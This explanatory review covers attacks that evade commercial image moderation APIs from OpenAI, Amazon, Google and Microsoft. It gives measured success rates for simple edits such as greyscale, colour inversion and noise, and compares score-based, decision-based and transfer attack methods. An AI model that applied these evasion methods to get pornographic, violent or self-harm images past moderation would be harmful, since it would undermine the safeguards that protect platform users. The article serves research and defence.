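# Evading commercial content-moderation APIs: what attacks on deployed services have shown

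## What moderation APIs do and how they can be attacked

Content moderation means deciding which posts, pictures and messages users can share on a website or app. These platforms often receive more material than people could review, so many use a moderation API for part of the job. This online service, which may be paid or free, takes an image or text and returns labels or scores for unwanted content such as nudity, violence or hate. OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer moderation APIs. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists online marketplaces, game companies, messaging platforms, media companies and suppliers of school software as likely customers.

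A trained model does the labelling, and users can deliberately cause it to make errors. For example, a user might alter a forbidden picture so that the model labels it harmless but people can still see what it shows. Researchers have tried this on live commercial services since the late 2010s and have reported success rates from about 1 percent to 100 percent. The rates vary partly because the studies defined success differently.

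### From upload to decision

When someone posts a photograph to an online marketplace that uses a moderation API, the marketplace's server sends the API a copy. The provider's model examines the photograph, and the API typically returns a list of categories with a score for each. The marketplace's own code compares those scores with limits the marketplace has set, then publishes the photograph, blocks it or holds it for human review. The user sees the outcome but not the scores.

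The API doesn't block content itself, so customers must decide how to act on its results. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and Google Cloud also leaves the decision to customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets a default threshold for its Rekognition image service. According to the AWS reference page *ModerationLabel*, Rekognition returns only labels with at least 50 percent confidence unless the customer specifies a different minimum. Cloudinary, which hosts images for other companies and can run them through Rekognition, also defaults to 0.5 and lets customers change the threshold for each category. Its worked example uses 0.85 for women's swimwear and 0.7 for explicit nudity. AWS also lets customers send low-confidence predictions to human reviewers.

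An image that scores 0.6 for nudity would therefore fail on a platform with a limit of 0.5 and pass on one with a limit of 0.7, although the model gave both platforms the same answer. Anyone who reports that an attack "beat" one of these services has had to pick a limit on behalf of an imaginary platform. (A real platform may also run checks of its own besides the API.)

### What the services return

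The big services report their results in different forms. For instance, Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes a service that returns its results as words, while Microsoft rates images on a severity scale.

| Service | Answer for an image | Categories that apply to images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | One overall yes-or-no flag, then a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category | Sexual content, violence, graphic violence and three kinds of self-harm content |
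| AWS Rekognition | A list of labels, each with a confidence from 0 to 100 and a place in a three-level hierarchy | Many, including nudity, violence, drugs, gambling and hate symbols |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | A likelihood for each category, in five steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | Adult, spoof, medical, violence, racy |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | A severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for each category | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |

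OpenAI's and Amazon's numbers measure the model's confidence that the content is present. Microsoft's number rates how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, so a 2 means the image is mild, not that the model is unsure whether it is severe. Google uses words because, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1 API*, coarse steps should keep results stable when the company upgrades the model. The coarse steps also matter for attacks because they usually hide small changes in the model's confidence.

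The categories have gaps even without an attack. OpenAI's hate and harassment categories cover only text, so an image sent without text scores 0 in them whatever it shows. Amazon's hierarchy is much broader. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* describes the current version, in which a picture of an armed attack might be labelled Weapon Violence, which is under Graphic Violence, within Violence. But the hierarchy also has labels for swimwear, alcohol and kissing, which many platforms allow.

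Providers update their moderation models. In February 2024, AWS introduced a new image model with 26 more labels and a third level in the label hierarchy (AWS, 2024). OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading its model and warns that customers who set their own score thresholds may have to recalibrate them. A success rate measured in 2019 may therefore describe a model that no longer exists, even if the product has kept its name.

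Some moderation products are being shut down. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity and that researchers have attacked and audited for years, will be available only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on March 15, 2027. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, grades severity, while Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* describes the old service as making a binary decision for each type of content. AWS closed Rekognition's batch image moderation to new customers from April 30, 2026 (AWS, 2026), but existing customers keep it, and the rest of Rekognition remains available, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*.

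### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack leaves the trained model unchanged and alters a harmful item so that the model labels it harmless while people still understand it. A poisoning attack corrupts the data or feedback from which the model learns, so that the model later makes errors the attacker wants. The attacker needs some way to influence the training data, and providers reveal little about how that could be done. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists information from users and "de-identified real-world data" among the training sources, alongside labelling by experts. Data from users is a possible route for poisoning, but its use in training doesn't show that an attacker could exploit it.

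How an evasion attack works depends on what the attacker knows about the model. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) make the usual distinction between white-box and black-box attackers in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, an early study of attacks on five cloud providers. A white-box attacker knows the model's design, parameters, training method and training data, and so can calculate which pixels to change, and in which direction, to lower the score fastest. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Each submission to the model is a query, and a flagged query is one that the model labels as unwanted content. On a platform, flagged queries may lead to a penalty such as a suspended account.

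Commercial services keep their models hidden, so attacks on them are black-box attacks. One of several types, the score-based attack, uses the confidence scores. The attacker makes a small change to an image, submits it, keeps the change if the score for, say, violence has dropped, and repeats until the score falls below the limit. This leaves a trail of near-identical submissions, which a defence called stateful detection tries to find by comparing a user's successive queries.

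In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label, safe or unsafe. This is harder, because most small changes leave the label as it was and so give the attacker no information. One common solution is to start with an image so heavily altered that the model already labels it safe, then move it back towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that the model still labels safe.

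The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means crafting an image against a surrogate model and then trying it on the real target. The surrogate is a model that the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the hidden one. White-box methods work on it because the attacker can see everything inside it. A transfer attack may need only a single query to the target, but it relies on two separately trained models making similar mistakes, which they sometimes do. The crudest approach uses neither feedback nor a surrogate. The attacker applies an ordinary edit, such as removing the colour, without knowing whether it will work.

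Which of these attacks a person can use depends on their access to the API. A platform's user learns only whether the photograph was posted, which is enough for a decision-based attack at most. If the user can find out which provider the platform uses, they might open a developer account with that provider and read the scores directly. Li and colleagues assume this second kind of attacker, a client of the cloud service who can query it a limited number of times. Their results are for the API itself, not for a platform that uses it.

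### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of items first flagged as unsafe that pass as safe after the change. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, a test of OpenAI's, Amazon's and Google's image services, write it as follows. Let $f(x)$ be the service's decision on an image $x$, and let $T(x)$ be the same image after a change $T$. Then

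$$\mathrm{ASR}(T)=\frac{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe and } f(T(x))=\text{safe}\}}{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}}$$

where # means "the number of". In one of their tests they sent OpenAI's service 1,000 pornographic images from a research collection. It flagged 912 of them and passed 88. They then turned the images grey, and 4.17 percent of the 912 now passed, which comes to 38 images.

The fraction excludes the 88 images that the service missed before any edit. The grey filter didn't cause those misses, and counting them would confuse missing an image in the first place with changing a correct answer because of an edit. Starting from the service's own first answer also avoids relying on the labels in research collections, which are sometimes wrong and don't always match what a provider means by unsafe.

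The attack success rate is therefore not the share of harmful images that get past the service. If the 88 images missed before the attack still passed in grey, 126 of the 1,000 would get through. That is 12.6 percent, about three times the attack success rate, and most of those images would have passed without the attack. Services also differ in how many images they miss before any attack. On the same 1,000 images, Amazon's missed 38 and Google's missed 15.

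The images in the denominator can also make a success rate misleading. Alecci and colleagues also ran OpenAI's service on 11,605 images from Hateful Memes, a collection in which picture and caption may be hateful only in combination. The service flagged 1,337 of them. But each meme was sent as an image alone, and OpenAI's hate categories always return 0 for images alone. The flags must have come from the sexual, violence and self-harm categories, so a success rate on this collection measures how often an edit removes flags in those categories and is very little use for judging hate detection.

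Someone also has to choose the threshold at which content counts as unsafe. OpenAI returns a yes-or-no flag, but Amazon and Google do not, so Alecci and colleagues made their own rule for each. They counted an image as unsafe on Amazon's service if it received any label at all, and on Google's if any category they considered came back "likely" or "very likely". The Amazon rule is demanding for an attacker, who has to remove every label, including swimwear. A platform that blocked at Google's "possible" would flag more of the original images and pass fewer of the altered ones. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the top label differed from the correct one, so rates from the two studies are not directly comparable, even for the same provider.

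### Measuring whether the image is still the same

A success rate also means little without a limit on how much the attack can change the image. Replacing the image with a plain grey rectangle would presumably get past every service. When Alecci and colleagues increased random pixel noise without limit, each of the 912 images that OpenAI's service had flagged passed at some noise level.

Studies therefore report how far the altered image has moved from the original. The simplest measure is a count of the pixels that differ, known as the L0 distance. Another is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which reflects the average size of the change. For ordinary images, whose colour values run from 0 to 255, it is

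$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between the two images' colour values. The result is in decibels, and higher means closer. Moving every value by 10 gives an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of about 28. Li and colleagues put visually acceptable images at between 20 and 40.

Structural similarity (SSIM) is designed to reflect more closely what a person would notice. It compares the two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and identical images score 1. Alecci and colleagues used a variant, MS-SSIM, that repeats the comparison at several levels of detail. For each image and adjustable edit, they set a minimum similarity and kept the strongest tested version that met it.

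These measures all compute the distance between two grids of numbers, but an evasion attack, by definition, must leave content that people still understand. The distance doesn't reliably show whether they do. Inverting an image's colours, as in a photographic negative, alters every pixel (no whole number from 0 to 255 is its own negative). That is the largest possible change by L0, yet most people can tell what a negative shows. Covering the one offensive word in a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel meme with a 100 by 50 black box changes at most half a percent of the pixels and keeps the PSNR at 23 or above, inside the acceptable range. But the meme has lost its meaning, so a model that now passes it has made no mistake.

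Alecci and colleagues describe the content of their inverted and grey images as still recognisable, but they did not test recognisability directly by showing people the altered images and asking what they saw. A grey photograph doesn't need such a test. Without one, though, we can only guess whether people would recognise the content of a photograph covered in black and white specks at the 0.6 minimum similarity used for one of the main comparisons.

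## Three views of how serious the attacks are

Researchers broadly agree that people can get harmful images past moderation APIs, but they disagree on how much this matters. Some think evasion is so easy that no platform should count on an API to stop a determined user. Others think laboratory attacks look more dangerous than they would be on a real platform. A third group thinks optimised attacks, in which a computer searches for a small change that makes the model misclassify the content, are mostly irrelevant because people who evade moderation use crude edits and coded language. These are loose groupings, and several researchers hold parts of more than one view.

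### Evasion is easy, so an API can't be a security boundary

In computer security, a boundary is a point that people without permission can't cross even when they try. A moderation API could be right about 95 percent of ordinary uploads and still not be a boundary, because someone trying to evade it chooses what to send. That person can try many edits and needs only one to get through.

Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that commercial detectors "are easily bypassed", and based much of their argument on how easy the services are to access. Cloud providers give new customers a number of free queries, and the team ran all its experiments within those allowances. Even an attacker who paid would have spent little, since the five providers charged between $0.17 and $1.50 per thousand queries. The edits that Alecci and colleagues tested in 2026 are even easier to carry out, since anyone can make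 them with ordinary image software and no knowledge of the model. A short script can apply them to thousands of pictures.

Defence is more expensive. Alecci and colleagues say a platform might have to add repeated checks of the same image, processing that allows for common edits, extra classifiers and human reviewers. The platform would have to run at least some of these checks on every upload. Li and colleagues point out that some defences also make the service worse for honest customers. If a provider returned only labels, attackers would lose the scores that guide them, but customers would find the results harder to interpret. A strict limit on queries would hinder websites that need to check many images quickly.

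Simple edits got some images past OpenAI's current moderation service, which is built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that handles both text and images, and it might be expected to recognise a picture whatever its colours. Alecci and colleagues conclude that moving to this kind of model doesn't by itself make moderation reliable. They also worry that, because the service is free and so attractive to small developers with no moderation system of their own, a single weakness could affect all of those developers' sites at once.

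The conclusion is only that a platform shouldn't rely on a moderation API alone, not that these APIs are useless. OpenAI similarly advises developers not to treat its scores as an automatic blocking decision. The harm in practice depends on how many platforms ignore that advice, and Alecci and colleagues give no figure for this.

### Laboratory attacks look more dangerous than they are

To do better than guessing, an attacker must query the hidden model or build a surrogate for it. Researchers who doubt the danger argue that both take more resources than most experiments assume.

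Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a decision-based attack with a low query count may still be useless in practice if many of those queries are flagged. Designers of these attacks had competed to reduce the total number of queries, which makes sense if every query carries the same risk. But on a social media site, users can upload a holiday photo with almost no risk, while they can lose their account over a flagged picture. In the attacks studied in the paper, at least half of the queries were flagged.

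Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a platform closes an account after ten flagged uploads, and a user applies an edit that works on 4 percent of pictures. If each upload is a new picture with the same chance of passing, the user gets an average of 0.4 pictures through before losing the account:

$$10\times\frac{0.04}{0.96}\approx 0.42$$

At a 4 percent success rate, an attacker loses more than two accounts for every picture posted. With an edit that works half the time, the attacker posts an average of ten pictures per account. A 4 percent success rate may therefore be close to worthless to the attacker, even though it sounds worrying for a service that handles millions of images.

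This argument has a gap, though, because the penalties come from platforms, not from the API. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial detector they attacked charged the same for flagged queries as for others, since its customers routinely send it sexual images. An attacker with a developer account might therefore test images on the API and upload only one that passes. The penalty for flagged queries then protects the platform only if the platform's other checks, or its own score limits, catch what the API passed.

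An attacker can avoid querying the target by using a surrogate model. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), Alecci, Conti and colleagues describe the trouble they had with this when they set out to test large companies' APIs. They had to train a surrogate without knowing what data the companies had used, how that data was split between classes (such as hateful and harmless), or how the companies had designed their models. In many earlier experiments, the attacker's model and the target had matched on all three.

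Testing on a target that matches the surrogate would make transfer attacks look more successful, because these attacks move a picture just across the surrogate's boundary between safe and unsafe. A target with different training or a different design has its boundary somewhere else, and the picture may still be on the unsafe side. In the researchers' own tests, mismatches reduced the attacks' success, especially when the two models had different designs.

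An attacker might be able to make the surrogate more like the target by training it on the target's answers, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this requires examples of what the target flags as well as what it passes. To get the flagged examples, the attacker would have to submit harmful pictures, which would produce the flagged queries that the surrogate was supposed to avoid.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn these doubts into a business calculation. A robust model is one that attackers can't easily fool, but it usually makes more errors on ordinary inputs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is wrong about attacks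 only as often as it is wrong about everything else. The two models make the same number of errors when

$$(1-p)(1-A)+p=1-A+z$$

which simplifies to $z=pA$. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having only if it stays above 94.05 percent. That leaves room to lose less than one percentage point, before counting the cost of training, which they say can easily be 100 to more than 1,000 times higher in computing terms. For most companies they recommend other safeguards, such as requiring registration and auditing a random sample of the model's decisions.

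However, the simple formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack did ten times the harm of an ordinary error, the platform could give up almost nine percentage points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, and they rate black-box evasion as a realistic threat to the average company. Their calculation is a reason to estimate the harm before adopting a robust model, but it doesn't show that the harm is small.

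### Real evaders don't need optimised attacks

Much of the research on evasion requires the altered image to look almost the same as the original. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, a study of pornographic advertising on two Chinese platforms, argue that real evaders have no reason to meet this requirement. Someone advertising a pornographic app can add visible noise, blur or a sticker over part of the picture, as long as viewers can still see what it shows and find the contact details.

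Some of these advertisers also replaced the names of messaging apps with jargon or similar-sounding words, apparently so that a text filter wouldn't recognise them. This works because writer and reader share knowledge that isn't built into the filter, and it requires no computation or access to the model. Yuan and colleagues also searched their collected images for optimised examples with almost invisible changes, and found none.

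Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, make a similar argument about attacks on machine learning in general. (A white-box attacker calculates gradients to decide how to change each pixel.) The paper grew out of a 2022 research seminar where, they recall, several industry participants said that "real attackers guess". Its authors include employees of Meta and the security company Norton.

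Their reasoning is economic. Any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defender can only increase the resources required, and an attacker will choose the method that requires the least. Attackers rarely have fooling a model as their goal. A spammer, for example, wants customers, and has no reason to try something more sophisticated if a decades-old trick brings them in.

They also argue that attackers face whole systems. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. It doesn't respond immediately, and a spammer may never learn which layer blocked a message, or whether a model processed it. This seriously hinders optimised attacks that depend on feedback. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise complain that researchers often study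 models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems.

Apruzzese and colleagues don't think the number of queries alone is a good measure of an attacker's effort either, because it leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the team that needed the fewest queries was the last of the top four to submit its solutions.

This view lacks direct evidence about what attackers don't do. If an optimised picture passed the filter and looked normal, people would have little reason to report it. Apruzzese and colleagues found no case of such an attack in a public database of AI incidents, but on whether real attackers use gradients, they concede that "we cannot prove it (yet)". They also quote a practitioner who says the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks, rather than the optimisation. If someone shared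 such a tool, other people could avoid most of that expense.

### Where the views overlap

Researchers who call evasion easy and those who call real evaders crude are partly describing the same thing. The edits that Alecci and colleagues tested in 2026, such as added noise and blur, are much like those Yuan and colleagues found in real advertisements. Platforms therefore have no reason to be reassured by the argument that evaders don't bother with optimised attacks. If anything, evasion looks more accessible because it takes so little skill.

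The doubts about laboratory attacks apply mainly to optimised ones. Turning a picture grey doesn't depend on a match between models or involve a long series of flagged queries. But the user still risks a penalty each time the edit fails, so the success rate of simple edits is important to both arguments.

Several authors have contributed to more than one view. Debenedetti and colleagues criticised existing attacks for drawing too many flags, then designed versions that drew fewer and used one to evade a commercial detector. Marco Alecci and Francesco Marchiori worked on both the 2023 paper about mismatched surrogates and the 2026 paper about simple edits. The later paper follows from the earlier one, because an attacker who can't rely on surrogates has reason to try a method that doesn't need them. Yuan and colleagues also ran the advertisements they found through four detectors, and more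 than a third got past all four, which supports the claim that evasion is easy.

Proponents of each view could probably accept that an API shouldn't be a platform's only check, but they would disagree about where to spend additional money. A more robust model makes sense if optimised attacks are a practical threat. If most evaders are advertisers using blur and slang, the money might do more good in detecting the advertisements or the accounts that post them.

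### The questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to seven questions of fact:

- How often do simple edits get past commercial detectors while leaving a picture that people can still understand? A high rate would make evasion cheap for anyone, whatever the limits of optimised attacks.
- Do attacks built on a surrogate still work when the hidden model has different training data and a different design?
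- How many queries does an attack need, how many of them are flagged, and can the attacker practise somewhere without a penalty?
- Does rewritten text get past moderation services? Most of the arguments above concern images, and changing a few words may be easier still.
- Can outsiders poison a moderation service? Raff and colleagues rate black-box poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, but that rating rests partly on their own judgement. A poisoned model could also affect every platform that uses it.
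- When a harmful post gets past the API, how often does something else on the platform stop it, such as a user's report or a check on the account?
- Can providers and platforms make evasion much more expensive without blocking too many harmless posts?

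## Whether simple image edits get past commercial detectors

Researchers first tried simple edits on commercial image services with ordinary photographs, not material a platform would ban. In April 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017), tested Google's general image-analysis service through its demonstration website. They added salt-and-pepper noise, which covers a picture in specks by setting randomly chosen colour values to their minimum or maximum. For each of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large research dataset, they started at 5 percent noise and added 5 percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. It labelled a teapot "Biology" and an airplane "Bird". The change took 14.25 percent noise on average, and 35 percent was enough for every photograph. In 40 portraits, the service stopped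 finding the face at an average of 23.8 percent.

The researchers inferred that someone could also get inappropriate images past a filter by adding noise, but they didn't report any tests of the service's ratings for adult or violent content. Because they raised the noise until each attack worked, the small amount of noise needed is more informative than the 100 percent success rate. After they filtered out the noise, the service returned mostly the original labels, so the noise hadn't destroyed the content of the pictures.

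Goodman and Wei (2019), two researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu, then tried more edits on more services in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*. They sent altered copies of 100 cat photographs to the general classifiers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, an image-recognition company. The edits were adding two kinds of noise, rotating the picture, and reducing it to a single colour or to grey, with four settings for each type. An edit succeeded if the top label was no longer "cat". The overall success rates, which seem to be for the most effective edit on each service, were 54 percent for Amazon and 98 to 100 percent for the others.

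The 100 percent escape rate was against Microsoft's classifier, which had recognised only 58 of the 100 cats before any edit. Goodman and Wei appear to count every wrong label as an escape. If so, up to 42 of the successes needed no attack.

A bigger problem with applying either study to moderation is that a moderation detector has a narrower job than a general classifier. A general classifier chooses among thousands of labels, so a small change might be enough for another animal to displace "cat" as the top label. A moderation provider also has more reason to expect that people will try to fool its detector.

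### Five moderation services in 2019

Li and colleagues tested moderation detectors from AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google, Baidu and Alibaba, although only pornography detection was available from all five. They collected 100 pornographic images, 100 violent ones and 100 of politicians from image searches, and shrank them all to the same small size. For each service, they kept only the images it flagged and dropped any with an ambiguous answer. A change from "very likely" to "likely" didn't count as a successful evasion.

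The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "approximately 100%" for simple edits, which is the best result from five edits: Gaussian noise (a small random amount added to each colour value), greyscale, conversion to pure black and white dots, salt-and-pepper noise, and extra brightness. For the last two, the researchers kept increasing the strength until the attack succeeded. Salt-and-pepper noise reached 100 percent on every detector this way, and presumably would on any detector, because enough specks will hide any image. Conversion to black and white dots got 88 to 100 percent of pornographic images through without this adjustment, but the researchers say it made the content much harder to see.

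Gaussian noise and greyscale are better guides, because Li and colleagues did not strengthen them image by image and both left the pictures in fairly good condition. On pornographic images, the results were:

| Service | Images flagged before editing, out of 100 | Passed with Gaussian noise | Passed in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 54 | 56% | 22% |
| Google | 90 | 54% | 4% |
| AWS | 84 | 46% | 11% |
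| Alibaba | 67 | 3% | 0% |
| Baidu | 95 | 2% | 0% |

The same noise that got about half of the flagged images past the three American services had almost no effect on the two Chinese ones. Li and colleagues speculate that Baidu and Alibaba had put more effort into detecting pornography because of stricter censorship in China. The results for violent images fit this idea, because the Chinese services had a much smaller advantage there. Noise got 43 percent of violent images past Alibaba, 45 percent past Baidu and 56 percent past Google.

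Baidu's results for greyscale are even more uneven. It caught every pornographic image in grey but missed 27 of the 32 violent images (84 percent) it had flagged before the edit. Its violence detector may have relied heavily on colour, perhaps the red of blood, although the sample is small. Good results in one category are little reason to call a company's moderation robust.

The paper also describes attacks that use many queries to search for a much smaller change to the image. The simple edits don't require this search, so they are the better test of whether an ordinary user could evade a detector.

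### Three moderation services in 2026

Alecci and colleagues ran a much larger test, sending about 600,000 queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They used seven edits. Greyscale, colour inversion (a photographic negative) and swapping the red, green and blue channels are fixed, while Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and two kinds of blur can be made stronger or weaker. All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic images, but only OpenAI's, which is free, received the other image collections.

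A single fixed edit usually failed to get pornography past the detectors. In eight of the nine combinations of edit and service, between 0.81 and 8.11 percent of the flagged images passed. The exception was colour inversion on Amazon's service, where 43.97 percent passed. At that rate, the user in the earlier example, who loses an account after ten flagged uploads, would post about eight pictures on average before losing it, compared with fewer than one at the other rates.

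Earlier work partly explains why negatives are so much harder to recognise than grey pictures. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained small image classifiers on normal pictures and tested them on negatives. On German traffic signs, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 98.54 to 12.66 percent, while the accuracy of ten people doing the same task fell only from 98.48 to 97.31 percent. The classifiers did better on negatives of animals and vehicles, which come in many colours, and the best one got 47.88 percent right. The paper's explanation is that a model learns to ignore colour only if its training pictures vary in colour.

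That can't be the whole explanation for Amazon. Greyscale removes all colour, but only 1.77 percent of Amazon's flagged images passed in grey. Swapping the channels makes the colours wrong, and only 3.12 percent passed. Of the three edits, only inversion turns light areas dark and dark areas light. Grey photographs are also common, so a provider's training data probably contains many of them, while negatives are rare. This is a guess about a hidden model, but if it's right, Amazon could probably fix much of the problem by training on negatives.

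A user could try all three fixed edits on each picture. Alecci and colleagues don't report how many images would pass under at least one edit, but adding the three rates gives an upper limit of 48.9 percent for Amazon, 13.6 percent for OpenAI and 8.2 percent for Google. The true figure would be lower if some images passed under more than one edit. So on Google's and OpenAI's services, at least 86 percent of the flagged pornographic images would still be flagged whichever of the three edits the user tried.

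Salt-and-pepper noise did better, getting 45.53 percent of flagged images past Amazon, 31.68 percent past Google and 30.37 percent past OpenAI at a minimum MS-SSIM similarity of 0.6. These rates are more meaningful than the 100 percent from 2019, because the researchers made one attempt per image at a set similarity instead of as many as it took to succeed. Success rates were lower when they required a closer match.

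### Adding the images that the services missed

For someone choosing a service, the images it missed before any edit matter as much as those it missed only after one, and counting them changes how the services compare.

Take colour inversion. Amazon flagged 962 of the 1,000 original images and lost 43.97 percent of them, or about 423. Google flagged 985 and lost 6.29 percent, or about 62. OpenAI flagged 912 and lost 8.11 percent, or about 74. The services had also missed 38, 15 and 88 images respectively at the start. Assuming that those images are still missed after inversion, the totals are

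$$\begin{aligned}\text{Amazon: } & 38+423=461\\ \text{Google: } & 15+62=77\\ \text{OpenAI: } & 88+74=162\end{aligned}$$

OpenAI's service has only a slightly higher attack success rate than Google's (8.11 against 6.29 percent), but it lets through more than twice as many images when everything that gets through is counted. Amazon's service is by far the worst on both measures, with a rate more than five times OpenAI's on the first and less than three times on the second.

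The same calculation gives these results for the other edits. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the number of images out of 1,000 that would get through.

| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 images | 15 images | 88 images |
| Greyscale | 1.77%, 55 images | 1.12%, 26 images | 4.17%, 126 images |
| Channel swap | 3.12%, 68 images | 0.81%, 23 images | 1.32%, 100 images |
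| Colour inversion | 43.97%, 461 images | 6.29%, 77 images | 8.11%, 162 images |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.53%, 476 images | 31.68%, 327 images | 30.37%, 365 images |

In two rows, the services rank differently by the edit's success rate than by the total number of images that get through. The channel swap succeeds less often against OpenAI's service than against Amazon's, but more images get past OpenAI's in total because it missed more before the edit. Salt-and-pepper noise has its lowest success rate against OpenAI's service, yet more images get past OpenAI's than Google's.

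These totals assume that an image a service missed would still be missed after editing. That may be wrong, and Alecci and colleagues didn't test it, since they evaluated the edits only on images that each service had flagged. If inversion made the services flag every missed image, the totals would go back to 423, 62 and 74. The true totals are presumably somewhere in between, and probably closer to the higher ones, since there's no obvious reason for a model to rate a negative as more pornographic than the original.

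The researchers also didn't check the collection's labels, so some of the missed images may have been harmless. But Google missed only 15 of the same 1,000 images, so it must have flagged at least 73 of the 88 that OpenAI missed. Some of those may have been merely suggestive, since Google has a "racy" category and OpenAI doesn't.

The thresholds also affect the ranking. If Alecci and colleagues kept Amazon's default minimum confidence of 50 percent, an image whose nudity score fell from 95 to 49 counted as safe. A platform that set the minimum at 30 percent would still have caught it, but would also have raised more false alarms.

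### Other kinds of content

OpenAI's service did much worse outside pornography. Alecci and colleagues tested it on Hateful Memes and on UnsafeBench, a collection of safe and unsafe images for testing image classifiers. From UnsafeBench they used only sexual, violent and self-harm images, 3,010 in all, of which OpenAI's service flagged 704. The attack success rates were as follows (those for memes, as explained earlier, are no guide to hate detection):

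| Edit | Pornography | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Channel swap | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |
| Colour inversion | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |

In UnsafeBench, self-harm images got past the detectors most easily, averaged over all the edits. Sexual images came next, and violent images were the hardest to get through at most levels of similarity.

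Alecci and colleagues interpret this as a difference in robustness between types of content. They may be right, but the images' starting scores could also explain it. The service may have scored most of the pornographic images well above its limit, for example at 0.95 or more, and many of the UnsafeBench images only just above it. Almost any edit changes the score slightly, which can be enough to get an image near the limit through even if the attack is weak. Li and colleagues recognized this problem in 2019 and checked that most of their images started with high scores. The 2026 paper doesn't give starting scores, so it's hard to tell whether the service's self-harm detection is easy to evade or those images were near the limit to begin with.

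The distinction between fragile and unsure matters less to a platform than to a researcher, because a self-harm picture that passes after a channel swap is on the site either way. It does affect the remedy, though. If the scores were close to the limit, the platform could lower its own limit for that category and catch many of the edited images, but a model that confidently misreads a photographic negative needs retraining.

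### Whether people can still recognise the images

None of these studies of commercial services reports a controlled test of whether people could still understand the edited images. They relied on similarity scores, which are a poor substitute for such a test, or on the researchers' own impressions.

The structure part of SSIM, which compares the pattern of light and dark in each patch, is

$$s=\frac{\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A\sigma_B+C}$$

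where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how much the brightness varies within the patch in each image, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures whether the two vary together, and $C$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a negative, every variation is the same size as in the original but in the opposite direction. So $\sigma_B=\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_{AB}=-\sigma_A^2$, which gives

$$s=\frac{-\sigma_A^2+C}{\sigma_A^2+C}$$

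Wherever the picture has any detail, $C$ is tiny in comparison and $s$ is close to −1, the bottom of the scale. The formula scores a negative as the opposite of the original, even though the people in the traffic-sign test read negatives almost perfectly. Alecci and colleagues applied their similarity limit only to the four adjustable edits. Applying it to all seven would probably have excluded colour inversion, the most effective of the fixed edits.

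The index can also be wrong in the other direction. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99, because people commonly convert images to grey before comparing them. It also shows that a plain grey square and a very fine black and white checkerboard score close to zero, though they can look identical from a normal distance. Fine specks of noise are somewhat like that checkerboard, so a speckled photograph that scores 0.6 may be easier to recognise than we would expect from the score, but we can't tell from the score alone.

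Experiments with people are more reassuring for an attacker. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people distorted photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. They ran 82,880 trials, with a handful of people in each experiment, and gave three image classifiers the same task. People and classifiers did about equally well on grey pictures, but people did clearly better on pictures with blur or random noise. Some distortions therefore leave an object recognizable to a person but not to a classifier of that period. Someone scrolling through a website also has much longer to look at an image than people had in these experiments.

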